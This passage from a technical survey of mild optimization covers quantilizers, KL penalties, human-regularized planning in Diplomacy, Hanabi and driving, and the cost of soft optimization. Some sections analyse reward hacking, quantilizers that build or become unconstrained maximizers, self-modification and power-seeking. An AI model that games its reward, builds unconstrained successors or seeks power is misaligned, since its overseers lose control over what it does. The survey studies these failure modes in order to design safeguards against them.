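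The check compares finished policies without training any with the penalty. ORPO might find a fourth policy that gains some true utility without hacking, as it did in Laidlaw and colleagues' version of the tomato game. The reference there was a good policy with some random actions added, so a better policy was close to it. Opryshko and colleagues' reference was trained in a version of the game without the exploit and transferred imperfectly to the full game. Occupancy penalties thus seem to work best when the base policy needs refining, and to fail when the best behaviour is very different from it.

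Their own method does not use a reference policy. When the agent has an experience whose reward differs from what it has learned to expect, the method simulates two short training runs, one with the experience and one without. It scores both resulting policies by the agent's current estimate of reward and discards the experience if including it lowers the score. In the four grid games and three simulated robot tasks, this performed nearly as well as training on the true utility, although it made training 1.8 to 4.2 times slower on the robot tasks.

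The method needs initial data without hacking, and it assumes the agent's first estimate of reward is sound. Opryshko and colleagues name the CoastRunners boat as a case where the method could fail. If the agent has already learned to value the points along the course, the check provides no grounds for rejecting going in circles to collect them.

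## Whether a quantilizer would build a maximizer

Caps and penalties limit what a system itself does, but the system could build or start a second system without those limits, and this may be a very good way to get a high score. Critics of satisficing, the strategy of accepting any plan that clears a threshold, raised this problem before anyone had proposed quantilizers.

### How settling for enough can lead to a maximizer

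Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, considered an agent that accepts any plan with a high enough expected utility. If its target is an expected nine paperclips, for instance, it accepts a 90 percent chance of ten. Suppose the agent can also rewrite its own code. A maximizer with the same utility function always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, so becoming one yields at least as much expected utility as remaining a satisficer. Becoming a maximizer is therefore an acceptable plan whenever the agent has any acceptable plan, and it may be the simplest one.

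Armstrong's post also cites a reader's example in which a satisficer's only acceptable plan is to rewrite itself as a maximizer. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she is offered 9 but can refuse them and take 10 instead. A satisficer would accept the 9, so before the toss Sally expects only 8.5. A maximizer would take the 10 and so expect 9, which meets the target.

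Another reader objected that Sally could decide in advance to refuse the 9 and stick to it. Armstrong took this as further support, because a satisficer that plans in this way already behaves like a maximizer. That is true of this game, but with a lower target Sally would have several acceptable strategies and no reason to prefer the best one.

The word "want" in Armstrong's title is therefore too strong. *Agents that don't become maximisers* explains the relationship more exactly. If a maximizer prefers policy A to policy B, A has higher expected utility, so A meets the satisficer's threshold whenever B does. This means a satisficer can always accept the maximizer's choice, but it may also accept policies that a maximizer would reject. Whether a satisficer becomes a maximizer depends on how it picks among acceptable policies, which the definition doesn't specify.

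A satisficer that can't edit its own code could still build a separate maximizer, which might keep running after the satisficer had met its target and stopped. LessWrong's *Mild optimization* compares this to a very intelligent person who gets lazy and, with only modest effort, builds an AI to do the work. The AI may not limit its own effort in the same way.

### Taylor's reply in numbers

Unlike a satisficer, a quantilizer doesn't accept every plan above a threshold. When MIRI announced Taylor's paper, it noted that maximizing can be a good way to satisfice without being a good way to quantilize. If delegating to a maximizer is "bizarre" under the base distribution γ, a quantilizer will avoid it, even if the maximizer would score higher than anything the quantilizer could do itself.

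The cap of 1/q on probability ratios shows how far this protection goes:

| How often people delegate to a maximizer | q = 0.1, at most | q = 0.01, at most | q = 0.001, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A quantilizer will probably come close to these limits, because plans that use a maximizer should rank near the top by proxy reward.

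A KL budget protects much less than quantilization does against an agent building a maximizer, since 13.8 nats is enough to make an action certain when its base probability is one in a million. After building the maximizer, the agent could behave exactly as people do, which adds no KL divergence, while the maximizer pursued the goal.

### When people build optimizers themselves

Taylor's reply works if delegation is rare under γ, but engineers often write optimizers, such as programs that search for the shortest delivery route or for profitable trades. Suppose 2 percent of human trading plans involve writing a program that searches for profitable trades, and these plans have the highest expected profits. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 then writes such a program 20 percent of the time, and a quantilizer with q = 0.02 or less always does.

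The bound on hidden cost still holds if an action does the same harm whoever takes it. In that case, if the programs people write are harmless, so are the quantilizer's. But a search program that does little harm on a trader's laptop might do far more on a system with a thousand times the computing power. Designers who estimate hidden cost from human experience would then underestimate it.

The cap limits how often the system delegates, but not what the maximizer does afterwards. Suppose human traders hand their accounts to a profit maximizer on one day in 10,000. A system that quantilizes each day with q = 0.1 may do so up to ten times as often, or on one day in 1,000. Over a year of 250 trading days, its chance of handing over the account is up to 22 percent, compared with 2.5 percent for people. Quantilizing a plan for the whole year protects well against harms that need many unusual steps,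 but handing over the account takes only one, so the limit is about the same, at 25 percent.

Lowering q makes this worse, because the probability of rare actions can then increase by the largest factor. An action that people take 30 percent of the time can become at most 3.3 times as likely, however small q is, but one that they take once in a million tries can become 1,000 times as likely at q = 0.001. Designers will want a small q for tasks that people find hard, and those are often the tasks where writing an optimizer helps most.

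A human base distribution γ protects better against self-modification than against building successors or assistants. People have no quantilizing step to switch off, so an exact model of human actions gives that action zero probability, though a learned model might give it some. People do build successors and assistants, so those actions have some probability under γ.

### Keeping the same way of deciding

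An agent is reflectively consistent if it approves of its own way of making decisions, for example when it considers building a successor. It is reflectively stable if it doesn't also approve of switching to a different one. LessWrong describes satisficing as consistent but not stable, since a satisficer may accept either a satisficer or a maximizer as its successor.

For mild optimization, LessWrong asks for more than a mild first system:

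- Replacing the mild part of the system with a maximizer must not count as mild, even if the change is easy and gets the task done.
- Building a second system that optimizes hard must not count as mild either, however little effort the first system spends on it. Building one that optimizes mildly could count.
- If optimizers arise as a side effect, inside the system or outside it, their power must count towards the total.

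These conditions are hard to turn into a rule. A thermostat also pushes part of the world towards a target, so the rule would have to distinguish ordinary devices from dangerous ones. Quantilizing avoids the need for such a rule by relying on γ. On LessWrong, quantilizing is regarded as a step towards stability because a quantilizer is less likely than a satisficer to become a maximizer.

An agent that can rewrite itself and cares only about its expected score also has a reason to stop choosing at random. In the boat race, a quantilizer with q = 0.3 averages 94 points, while circling in the lagoon scores 120, so the boat's agent would gain 26 points by always circling. *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* gives the general result that, for an agent that maximizes the expected value of one utility function, a random mixture of options can be best only if every option in the mixture is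 best.

The post's solution is to change the agent's goal. The agent considers every utility function whose average distance from the proxy reward under γ is at most k, and it scores each strategy by its lowest value under any of them. As in Taylor's worst-case argument, the strategy with the highest score is a quantilizer. For the boat with k = 2, removing the randomness would lower this score from 87.3 to −80, so the agent no longer has a reason to remove it.

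The post also proves that this can last as the agent learns about the world. If the agent updates its set of utility functions in a particular way after each observation, it never expects to do better by adopting another goal. The update depends on what the agent would have done in situations that did not occur. If its policy would have served one of the possible utility functions very well in those situations, the agent can pay less attention to that function now. The post calls this dependence undesirable.

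This kind of stability does not guarantee safety. The agent has to treat k as fixed, and k has to be right. Suppose γ gives a one-in-1,000 chance of building a maximizer that does a million units of harm the proxy ignores. The average error under γ is then at least 1,000, so k = 2 is far too low. If building the maximizer ranks at the top, a quantilizer with q = 0.3 does it once in 300 tries on average, and still has no incentive to change how it decides.

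### Quantilizing the choice of goals and procedures

Designers rarely know a safe γ or an accurate proxy reward, and a program that searches for better ones could exploit errors in whatever standard it uses to judge them. Abram Demski proposed in 2018 to quantilize that search too, along with the search for the standard, and so on at every level. He calls this recursive quantilization. A fuller version, in *Recursive Quantilizers II*, works with question-answering systems, programs that can be asked about anything, including how to judge other programs:

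1. People supply a starting distribution over question-answering systems that they consider safe, and a rough way to score them.
2. A quantilizer uses both to produce a new distribution over systems.
3. The program draws two systems independently from the new distribution. It asks one for a better way to score systems and the other for a better safe distribution, then quantilizes again using their answers.
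4. It repeats step 3 until another round changes nothing.

Exact quantilizing would take too much computation, so a learned model approximates the distribution after each round. No system evaluates itself. People's feedback directly shapes the first round. Systems in later rounds may interpret that feedback less literally, which should help when people have made mistakes.

Demski lists several unsolved problems, including how risk could grow over repeated rounds of quantilizing. If a catastrophe has probability c under γ, one round limits its probability to c/q, but each further round can divide that limit by q again. With c at one in a million and q = 0.1, the limit reaches 100 percent after six rounds. Each round might instead get better at spotting catastrophes. If the first round added a risk of one in 100,000 and each later round added half as much as the previous one, the total would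 stay below one in 50,000. Demski does not know how to show that the improvement would be large enough.

Errors can also compound. If a round draws a poor scoring rule, that rule helps choose the systems that write the next rule, and nothing necessarily corrects the mistake. Finding a good system may also take more optimization than the bound can support. Suppose one system in a billion under γ is capable and has the right values, while a hundred in a billion are capable and have coherent but wrong values. Finding the good one requires a q of about one in a billion, and c/q is then 100, so the bound provides no limit.

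A commenter on the post suggests sampling only systems close to the current one and continuing only if each round lowers the estimated risk, perhaps by half. But closeness is hard to define, because a system could answer almost every question as its predecessor did and differ only in proposing a scoring rule that later favours the wrong values. People would also have to judge distributions over systems that themselves propose distributions, which is much harder than judging a plan. Demski concludes that quantilizers may be the wrong starting point for this project.

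### Power-seeking without a maximizer

A quantilizer might also seek power itself. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, count how many goals would lead an agent to seek power. In their main example, Pac-Man can go left and die, or go right and reach either a cherry or an apple. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. Death is best in two of them, so a maximizer stays alive in the other four.

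The theorem generalizes this count. A decision rule is retargetable if swapping utilities between outcomes can turn any goal that makes it choose from a small set of outcomes, such as death, into one that makes it choose from a larger set, such as the fruits. If there are always n such swaps, and they all lead to different goals, then at least n times as many goals make the rule choose from the larger set as from the small one. Seeking power here means moving to states from which the agent could do well at a wide range of goals, and staying alive is usually one way to do this.

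Many rules besides maximizing are retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli's result for quantilizers takes a uniform base distribution, in which every outcome is equally likely. The base matters a great deal, as the chance that a quantilizing Pac-Man survives shows:

| Where death ranks | Uniform base, q = 1/3 | Uniform base, q = 2/3 | Base that dies 98% of the time, q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0% | 50% | 0% |
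| Second | 100% | 50% | 10% |
| Worst | 100% | 100% | 20% |

With a uniform base, survival is at least as likely as death under most goals. But the uniform base already gives survival a probability of two thirds, so it favors power-seeking before any optimization. With the third base, death is more likely than survival under every goal. In general, if γ gives power-seeking outcomes a total probability of less than half of q, the cap keeps the quantilizer's probability of reaching them below half, whatever its goal.

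Whether a quantilizer with a human base distribution would seek power depends on the kind of power. People stay alive, save money and keep their options open, so the quantilizer will too, mostly harmlessly. People very rarely try to seize control of a government, and the cap on how much a quantilizer can raise an action's probability keeps such attempts rare unless q is tiny. A more worrying case lies between these two: people often gather more money, influence or computing power than a task needs. Because these resources help with most goals, plans that gather them may make up much of the top of the ranking, and a quantilizer with a small q would then choose them often.

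The theorem also gives every rearrangement of a goal equal weight, although designers don't choose goals at random. When Turner and Tadepalli extend the theorem to trained systems that take power from people, they present the extension as speculation.

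## Human-regularized planning in games and driving

A base distribution learned from people can also help a system whose goal is exactly right, if it must fit in with people to succeed. Researchers have applied this to board games, card games and simulated traffic by training or planning with a KL penalty toward a policy learned from human data.

### Why practising against copies is not enough

Many game programs learn by self-play, or playing against copies of themselves. This works well in two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss, such as chess and Go, because self-play can find a strategy that, in a balanced game, does not lose on average against any opponent. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that this guarantee disappears when players have to cooperate,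 because there may be many ways to cooperate and people use only a few of them. An agent that learned a conversational game by self-play would almost certainly not invent English, however much computing power it had.

The same problem arises in driving. In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) note that cars trained with copies of themselves have no reason to prefer one side of the road. They may also drive closer together than human reaction times allow, because every other car reacts exactly as they do.

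A policy's self-play score doesn't show how easily people can work with it. *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (2023) describes three policies for a cooperative game that are all optimal when played with copies of themselves, but one is clearly easier for people to work with.

Much of the research uses Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. All players write their orders at the same time, and a player can order a unit to support someone else's. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they signal through their orders. When a game ends in a draw, a player's score is the square of their centre count divided by the sum of all players' squared counts. Seven equally good players therefore average 14.3 percent each.

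Meta's DORA agent learned Diplomacy from scratch by self-play. It was superhuman in a two-player version, but it did badly in the seven-player game when playing with anyone except copies of itself. Even two agents trained separately by the same method can each do badly among copies of the other, because they learned incompatible conventions.

### How piKL plans a move

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced a planning method called piKL, which looks for good moves but charges for departing from human ones. In Diplomacy it works as follows:

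1. A neural network learns from human games to predict the orders people give. This imitator is the base distribution γ. Another network learns to estimate the players' final scores from a position.
2. On each turn, the program samples up to 30 likely actions for each player from the imitator. An action is a full set of orders for that player's units.
3. The program simulates the turn many times. For each player, it keeps a running average Q(a) of how well action a would have done against the other players' choices so far. In each round, the player picks a with probability proportional to exp( (Q(a) + λ·ln γ(a)) / (κ + λ) ), where κ shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on.
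4. The program averages the agent's policies over all the rounds and draws its real orders from the result.

Once κ is negligible, the formula in step 3 becomes γ(a)·exp(Q(a)/λ), which is exponential tilting with a penalty weight of λ. Many rounds are needed because each player's Q depends on the other players' policies, which are also changing. piKL is a form of regret minimization. A player's regret is how much higher its payoff, including the KL penalty, would have been under the best fixed policy in hindsight, and with piKL the average regret per round goes to zero.

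Jacob and colleagues proved that the averaged policy's KL divergence from the imitator is at most D/λ, where D is the range of possible rewards. With scores between 0 and 1, this bound is 10 nats per turn at λ = 0.1 and 1,000 nats at λ = 0.001, which is too loose to constrain the policy much. A smaller λ brings the policy closer to optimal play. In two-player zero-sum games, the policies are within λ·ln(1/p) of an equilibrium of the original game, where p is the imitator's probability for its least likely action. If p is one in 1,000, that gap is 0.69 at λ = 0.1 and 0.007 at λ = 0.001.

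### Playing strength and resemblance to people

The table shows how one piKL agent scored against six copies of the imitator in Diplomacy:

| Penalty weight λ | Average score, percent |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21.1 |
| 0.01 | 44.2 |
| 0.001 | 52.7 |
| 0.0001 | 49.7 |
| 0.00001 | 46.9 |
| 0 (no penalty) | 46.5 |

At λ = 0.1, the agent predicted human orders as accurately as the imitator and scored well above an equal share. At λ = 0.001, it scored higher and predicted human orders more accurately than search without a penalty. DORA predicted only 29.1 percent of human orders. Against a mixed group of agents, the λ = 0.001 version had a much smaller advantage over unpenalized search, averaging 32.9 percent to its 31.7 percent, each with a standard error of 0.7.

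In chess and Go, planning improved the prediction of human moves. The standard planning method in these games, Monte Carlo tree search, explores possible continuations and behaves approximately as if it had a KL penalty for departing from its starting policy. Jacob and colleagues used human imitators as starting policies and varied the strength of this penalty. An imitator of chess players rated 1900 to 1999 predicted 53.2 percent of their moves by itself, 54.3 percent when combined with search under a moderate penalty, and 52.4 percent with search under the weakest penalty they tried. For Go professionals, the figures were 57.8, 58.5 and 57.1 percent. With some settings that improved prediction, the search also won more than 90 percent of games against the imitator.

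A likely reason is that people plan ahead and a pure imitator does not, so a little planning makes the imitator both stronger and more humanlike. In chess, the improvement was larger for stronger players, which fits this explanation.

Tree search penalizes KL(γ‖π), while piKL penalizes KL(π‖γ). Jacob and colleagues found that the choice didn't matter for their purposes, although only a limit on KL(π‖γ) rules out actions that people never take.

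### Modelling players of different kinds

Using a single λ models all players as equally attached to habit. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore developed DiL-piKL (for "distributional lambda"), in which each simulated player draws a new λ in every round, usually from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. The higher the λ, the more a player follows human habit instead of calculating which action is best.

Bakhtin and colleagues used DiL-piKL in self-play to train an agent called Diplodocus. DiL-piKL chose the moves, and networks learned from the resulting games to propose actions and value positions, while the human-imitation model stayed fixed. They trained a "Low" version with λ values of 0.0001 and 0.1, and a "High" version with 0.01 and 0.1.

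Diplodocus used λ = 0.0001 when choosing its own orders on every turn except the first. A penalty that weak hardly restrains the agent. The human data mainly helped it predict the other six players.

The researchers then held a 200-game tournament with 62 people, ranging from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one agent. The players knew that an agent was present but not which player it was. They were paid by the hour, to discourage collusion. Each of four agents played 50 games. Besides Diplodocus and DORA, the researchers entered BRBot, which trained without a penalty on its own play against opponents that simply imitated people. The ranking covers the 43 participants, human and AI, who played at least five games:

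| Participant | Games | Average score, percent (± standard error) | Rank by Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 50 | 27 ± 4 | 1 |
| Highest-rated person | 13 | 25 ± 6 | 2 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 50 | 26 ± 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | 50 | 23 ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | 50 | 13 ± 3 | 32 |

The standard errors are too large to show that Diplodocus is better than the best people or BRBot. A contractor also ended many of the first 80 or so games too early. Diplodocus did score higher than BRBot in a separate test among AI agents, with 1,000 games for each agent tested. Its versions scored 28 and 29 percent and BRBot scored 18 percent, with standard errors of about 1 percentage point. Bakhtin and colleagues think that BRBot overfitted to the models it trained against, which imitate people but blunder more than they do.

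Three expert players also reviewed games without knowing which agent had played. All three chose a Diplodocus version as the strongest and as the one they would most like to cooperate with, but they disagreed about which version. One called Diplodocus-Low "exceptional" and another called it "very weak". One expert said DORA seemed to predict people's behavior poorly and not to account for vindictiveness.

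Meta's Cicero plays the full game of Diplomacy, in which players negotiate by sending messages. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes how it combines a language model with planning and reinforcement learning. Cicero infers the other players' beliefs and intentions from the conversation, plans its moves, and writes messages that further its plans. Its planner is a form of piKL whose imitator uses both the conversation and the board. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 percent of participants who had played more than one game. This result is for the whole system, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

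### Cooperating at cards

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. They give each other a limited number of hints and try to play the cards in order, for a maximum score of 25. A hint is useful only if the partner understands what it implies, so conventions matter a lot.

Jacob and colleagues tested a Hanabi version of piKL with an imitator trained on about 236,000 human games. Two copies of each agent played together:

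| Penalty weight λ | Human moves predicted, percent | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 25.3 | 20.0 |
| 0.5 | 56.0 | 23.7 |
| 1 | 60.2 | 23.4 |
| 2 | 62.4 | 22.9 |
| Imitator, no search | 63.6 | 19.7 |

Each copy plans as if its partner were the plain imitator. Without a penalty, both copies move far from the imitator and their predictions of each other fail. The penalty keeps those predictions roughly right, so the pair scores higher. (The values of λ are larger than in Diplomacy because Hanabi scores run to 25 instead of 1.)

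Playing well with a copy doesn't establish that an agent can play well with people. A common approach is to train an imitator of people and then train an agent to be its best partner. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, point out two weaknesses. The imitator usually plays worse than the people it copies, and the agent may learn odd moves that happen to get a good response from the imitator but would confuse a person. Their method, piKL3, has three steps:

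1. Use penalized search, with λ drawn from a range of values, to generate games at several skill levels. Train a new human model on them and repeat, always with the original imitator as the base.
2. Train a partner for this model by reinforcement learning, adding λ·ln γ(a) to each action's estimated value, where γ is the original imitator.
3. During play, search for better moves with a strong pull toward the trained partner, so that the search corrects only serious mistakes.

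The original imitator averaged 19.7 when paired with itself. The improved human models averaged 21.8 to 22.7 when each was paired with itself, and 23.0 to 23.3 with the trained partner. In trials with people, piKL3 did better than human experts when both were paired with unfamiliar players of mixed ability. It also did better than an ordinary best response to an imitator when experts played repeatedly with each.

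piKL3 would be a weak safety measure. Step 2 uses the log-probability bonus, under which an agent settles on a single action. That suits Hanabi, where being predictable to a partner is an advantage. Step 3 measures distance from the trained partner instead of from people.

*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) offers a standard test for Hanabi agents. The test uses stand-ins for people, trained on a large collection of human games. The paper calls for methods that make better use of limited human data, and says that validating the stand-ins will ultimately require them to play with real people.

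### Driving among people

Cornelisse and Vinitsky applied the idea to simulated cars. They trained an imitator on 200 nine-second traffic scenes, 30 minutes of driving in all, from a public dataset recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo. They then trained cars by self-play, using PPO plus a small KL penalty toward the imitator. A car earned 1 point for reaching its destination and nothing otherwise, and it was removed from the scene if it crashed or left the road. They left out rewards for following road rules or keeping a safe distance because they expected the human data to supply these habits.

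The next table gives results on 10,000 new scenes, in percent. In the first two columns of figures, one policy drives every car. In the last two, it drives one car while the others replay recordings of human drivers:

| Policy | Reaches goal, with copies | Collides, with copies | Reaches goal, with recorded drivers | Collides, with recorded drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 49.2 | 14.1 | 44.0 | 14.4 |
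| Self-play, no penalty | 85.7 | 8.9 | 67.4 | 27.3 |
| Self-play with penalty | 86.7 | 6.4 | 76.3 | 14.7 |

The penalty made little difference to how often cars reached their goals among copies, but it nearly halved collisions with recorded drivers. The abstract reports better figures (93 percent reached the goal and 3 percent collided) because they come from the training scenes with copies. Some collisions with recorded drivers are unavoidable, since those drivers can't brake or swerve in response. Cars trained directly among recordings, with the same kind of penalty, collided less (11.4 percent) but reached their goals less often (72.7 percent).

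The penalized cars also drove more like people. On the training scenes, one setting reduced their average distance from the recorded human paths by about 60 percent, while the share reaching their goals fell by about 1 percentage point.

Replaying the human drivers' reconstructed actions took cars off the road more than 12 percent of the time, but the trained cars went off the road only 2 to 4 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning could correct this fault in the human data because a car that left the road also lost its reward.

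A successor, *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), studies how much human driving data is needed. It pairs 30 minutes of this data, 0.04 percent of Waymo's full training set, with about 60 years of simulated driving. Cars trained without the human data drive aggressively and squeeze through narrow gaps, while cars trained with it wait for others to pass and coordinate better with stand-ins for human drivers. The small amount needed is encouraging for learning common habits, but 30 minutes of ordinary driving contains few emergencies, if any.

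### When the score is the real goal

These experiments are good evidence that a human base distribution improves results when success depends on people, but much weaker evidence that it protects against a faulty goal. In Diplomacy and Hanabi, the final score is exactly what the designers want, so the penalty has no hidden cost to limit. The penalty could still reduce planning errors caused by the agents' learned estimates of the score, which are probably least reliable in positions that people rarely reach. But those errors show up in the final score, whereas a hidden cost would not.

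The driving experiments come closer, since the reward omitted things that matter. Still, the designers knew what they had omitted, and they did not reward anything harmful. Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic task is a harder test, because its reward for average speed led cars to block an on-ramp.

Researchers can rely on the score to choose λ only if the score is the true goal. For Diplodocus's own moves, the λ that scored best imposed almost no penalty. Designers with a faulty proxy reward would also be tempted to lower λ to raise the score, just as they would be tempted to lower a quantilizer's q.

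## What mild optimization costs, and who is working on it

A system that optimizes mildly gives up some proxy reward, and finding good outputs by sampling takes computing time. MIRI acknowledged the first drawback when it announced Taylor's paper, saying that agents that avoid extraordinary strategies would reduce "both the benefits and the risks" of AI systems smarter than people.

### The price of a small q

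A program that knows the cutoff score for the top fraction q can draw from γ until an output reaches that score, which takes 1/q draws on average. The table assumes 1,000-token answers, an illustrative price of one dollar per million tokens, and scores that follow a bell curve under γ.

| q | Average draws | Tokens | Cost per answer | Average score, in standard deviations above γ's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
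| 0.1 | 10 | 10,000 | 1 cent | 1.75 |
| 10^−3 | 1,000 | 1 million | $1 | 3.37 |
| 10^−6 | 1 million | 1 billion | $1,000 | 4.95 |
| 10^−9 | 1 billion | 1 trillion | $1 million | 6.16 |

Many questions are worth spending a dollar on, so q = 10^−3 is affordable. At q = 10^−9, one copy of a model producing 100 tokens a second would need more than 300 years to give a single answer, and 10,000 copies would need nearly 12 days. Going from 10^−3 to 10^−9 costs a million times as much but raises the score by less than a factor of two.

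Adam Jermyn, in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, measures the gain in bits, where each bit halves the set of outputs being considered. A quantilizer adds log2(1/q) bits of selection, about 10 bits at q = 10^−3 and 30 at q = 10^−9. He suspects that developers would get more from spending the money on a bigger model trained for longer. They pay for training once but for sampling with every answer. But a bigger model is a new base distribution, so someone has to measure again how often it does harm.

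In a small world with known rules, a program can calculate a quantilizer's policy directly instead of sampling, as Kosoy showed in *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (2018). For language models, a commenter on Jermyn's post suggests instead training a student model on the filtered outputs, which resembles distilling best-of-n.

Benjamin Kolb (2025), in *Scalable Soft Optimization*, a project proposal, describes how reinforcement learning might do the same job. A network learns to estimate, partway through an output, the chance that the finished output will land in the top group. The system then chooses each next step with this probability:

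γ(step | so far) × P(top | so far, step) / P(top | so far)

When we multiply these probabilities along a whole output, every estimate cancels except the first, which is q, and the last, which is 1 for an output in the top group. A single draw therefore produces that output with probability γ(x)/q, exactly as a quantilizer would. This works only if the estimates are right, and their errors also multiply along the sequence.

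A sharp threshold is awkward for training, because every output below it counts as equally bad. Kolb therefore replaces it with a smooth curve:

π(x) = γ(x)·σ((r(x) − T)/s) / Z

T is the threshold score, s sets how gradual the change is, σ is the function from the DPO loss, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Well below T, an output's probability rises exponentially with its score, as in exponential tilting with β = s. Above T the curve levels off, so no probability ratio can exceed 1/Z. For the boat with T = 95 and s = 5, the policy averages 95 points and goes to the lagoon 7 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent under exponential tilting with β = 5.

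A developer could try this by smoothly capping the reward in an existing training program. But a high total reward may come from luck, and an agent that chooses actions as if it could also choose its luck will gamble. Kolb expects a standard correction to prevent the gambling, though he would want further adjustments.

### Whether more power always brings more danger

Jermyn's main objection would apply even with unlimited compute. A single sample from γ, a model of good people, is very unlikely to take over the world and just as unlikely to solve a hard problem in quantum chemistry. He concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its base model to the extent that it is more powerful.

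The mathematics partly supports him. The argument that limits hidden cost to 1/q times its average under γ works for any quantity that is never negative, so it limits benefits too. Suppose one plan in a million solves the chemistry problem and another one in a million is a disaster. With q = 10^−3, the quantilizer has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the solution on each try. To find it reliably, the designers need q near one in a million, where the bound no longer rules out a disaster on every try.

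But multiplying the rates of success and disaster by the same factor doesn't make them equally likely, because their starting rates can differ. If one plan in 1,000 solves the problem and one in a billion is a disaster, a quantilizer with q = 10^−3 can succeed every time while causing the disaster at most once in a million tries. And if disasters are unrelated to the score, selecting high-scoring plans doesn't change how often they occur. Jermyn worries that they will be related, since a plan by a brilliant and deceptive author would score well.

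One commenter replies that quantilizers were never meant to make generative models safer. The commenter argues that quantilizers should be safer than systems that don't start from a generative model, when the training distribution is safe and the task needs only light filtering. The commenter thus concedes most of what Jermyn claims. Jermyn's argument seems right for problems people almost never solve, but much weaker for problems they occasionally solve.

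Another commenter notes that the guarantee fails if hidden cost has no upper limit, and Jermyn doubts that useful limits exist. Strictly, only the average cost under γ needs a limit, so a single action's cost can be arbitrarily large. But the designers must know a limit on that average, which is still a demanding requirement.

### An optimizer that sends a short message

A forum post of November 2021 makes a different objection: a quantilizer is practically the same thing as a perfect optimizer whose output can be only log2(1/q) bits long. With q = 10^−9 that is 30 bits, about six letters of text. The argument starts from random strategies and runs in both directions:

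- Anything that takes n bits to describe turns up about once in 2^n random strategies. A quantilizer with q a little below 2^(−n) therefore does at least as well as the best n-bit strategy.
- A fixed random-number program can generate a long list of strategies. Some entry among roughly the first 2^n will be in the top 2^(−n), and its position on the list takes about n bits to write down. An optimizer limited to slightly more than n bits can name that entry, so it does at least as well as the quantilizer.

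MIRI researchers had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its output and were not satisfied with the idea, so the post's author counts quantilizers as a failure.

The best reply is that this depends on the base distribution. Suppose people steer a coffee-making robot by joystick and succeed half the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.25, built on a model of those people, corresponds to a perfect optimizer that sends two bits, and those bits can only select among things the people might have done, not describe an arbitrary program. If the base were random motor commands, q would have to be astronomically small for the robot to do more than twitch, and the message corresponding to such a small q would be long enough to describe almost anything.

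The equivalence also concerns performance and holds only up to a fixed number of extra bits. Ten extra bits loosen the cap on probability ratios about a thousandfold. An optimizer choosing from a fixed list takes the same entry every time, so if that entry is disastrous, disaster is certain, whereas a quantilizer draws a new sample each time. A program that samples and ranks also need not contain a powerful planner, while a superintelligence behind a two-bit channel might find a way around it.

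### Limiting impact only where it matters

Taylor's targeted-impact variant, which keeps impact low only in a chosen domain, is meant to avoid the equal trade between gain and risk. According to MIRI, it might bring much more gain than risk. Jermyn could not tell it apart from ordinary quantilizing and asked readers to explain the difference, but none of the replies to his post explains it.

There is at least one way to give the idea content. Suppose hidden cost depends only on d, an action's effect in the protected domain. The usual argument then applies to effects instead of actions, for any strategy S:

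E_S[C] ≤ (largest value of S(d)/γ(d)) × E_γ[C]

Suppose a system writes a computer-checked proof and a covering note for mathematicians, and only the note could do harm, say by misleading its readers. The system could search for the proof without restriction. If no note became more than ten times as likely as under γ, the average harm would be at most ten times the average under γ.

This variant requires someone to name every way the system could cause harm. If the proof file exploits a bug in the checking program, the bound on notes doesn't limit the resulting harm. Hidden harms are by definition the ones designers failed to name, so the variant looks most useful for systems that can affect very little outside their task.

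### Who would accept the price

Cohen and colleagues write that they have "no roadmap to A+ performance" for their cautious imitator, only one to performance that is decently superhuman and not catastrophic. The imitator's requests for help also take up people's time.

Competition discourages mild optimization. A company that optimizes less sees its scores fall at once, and the disaster it avoids may never have happened. If the disaster would have harmed everyone, the company also gets only a small part of the benefit of preventing it. Many developers of reasoning models have already dropped the KL penalty because it limited their scores. A rule that bound every competitor would change these incentives, but it would need some way to check compliance. Counting the samples a deployed system draws is probably easier than measuring how far a secret training run has moved a model from its starting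 point.

Buyers who lose more from one bad failure than they gain from a better average might accept weaker average performance without a rule requiring it. Hospitals and firms that run industrial plants are plausible examples, since they already pay for safety margins. The loss in performance is also small on tasks where people succeed fairly often. In the coffee example, four draws are enough on average, and harm becomes at most four times as likely as when a person does the task.

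One hope in the forum literature is that a modest gain will be enough for research. A softly optimizing assistant would use demonstrations that people had graded to run an experiment or solve a mathematical problem, and its users would apply it to finding a more permanent solution to AI alignment. Nobody knows whether people can solve alignment problems one time in a thousand or one in a billion.

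### Research since 2016

MIRI's researchers listed mild optimization among eight open problems in a 2016 agenda for advanced machine learning. They observed that many AI systems of the time were mild only because they lacked the resources to be anything else. They also pointed to computer games, whose designers deliberately limit how far ahead the computer player searches so that people enjoy playing against it. The agenda suggested three lines of work:

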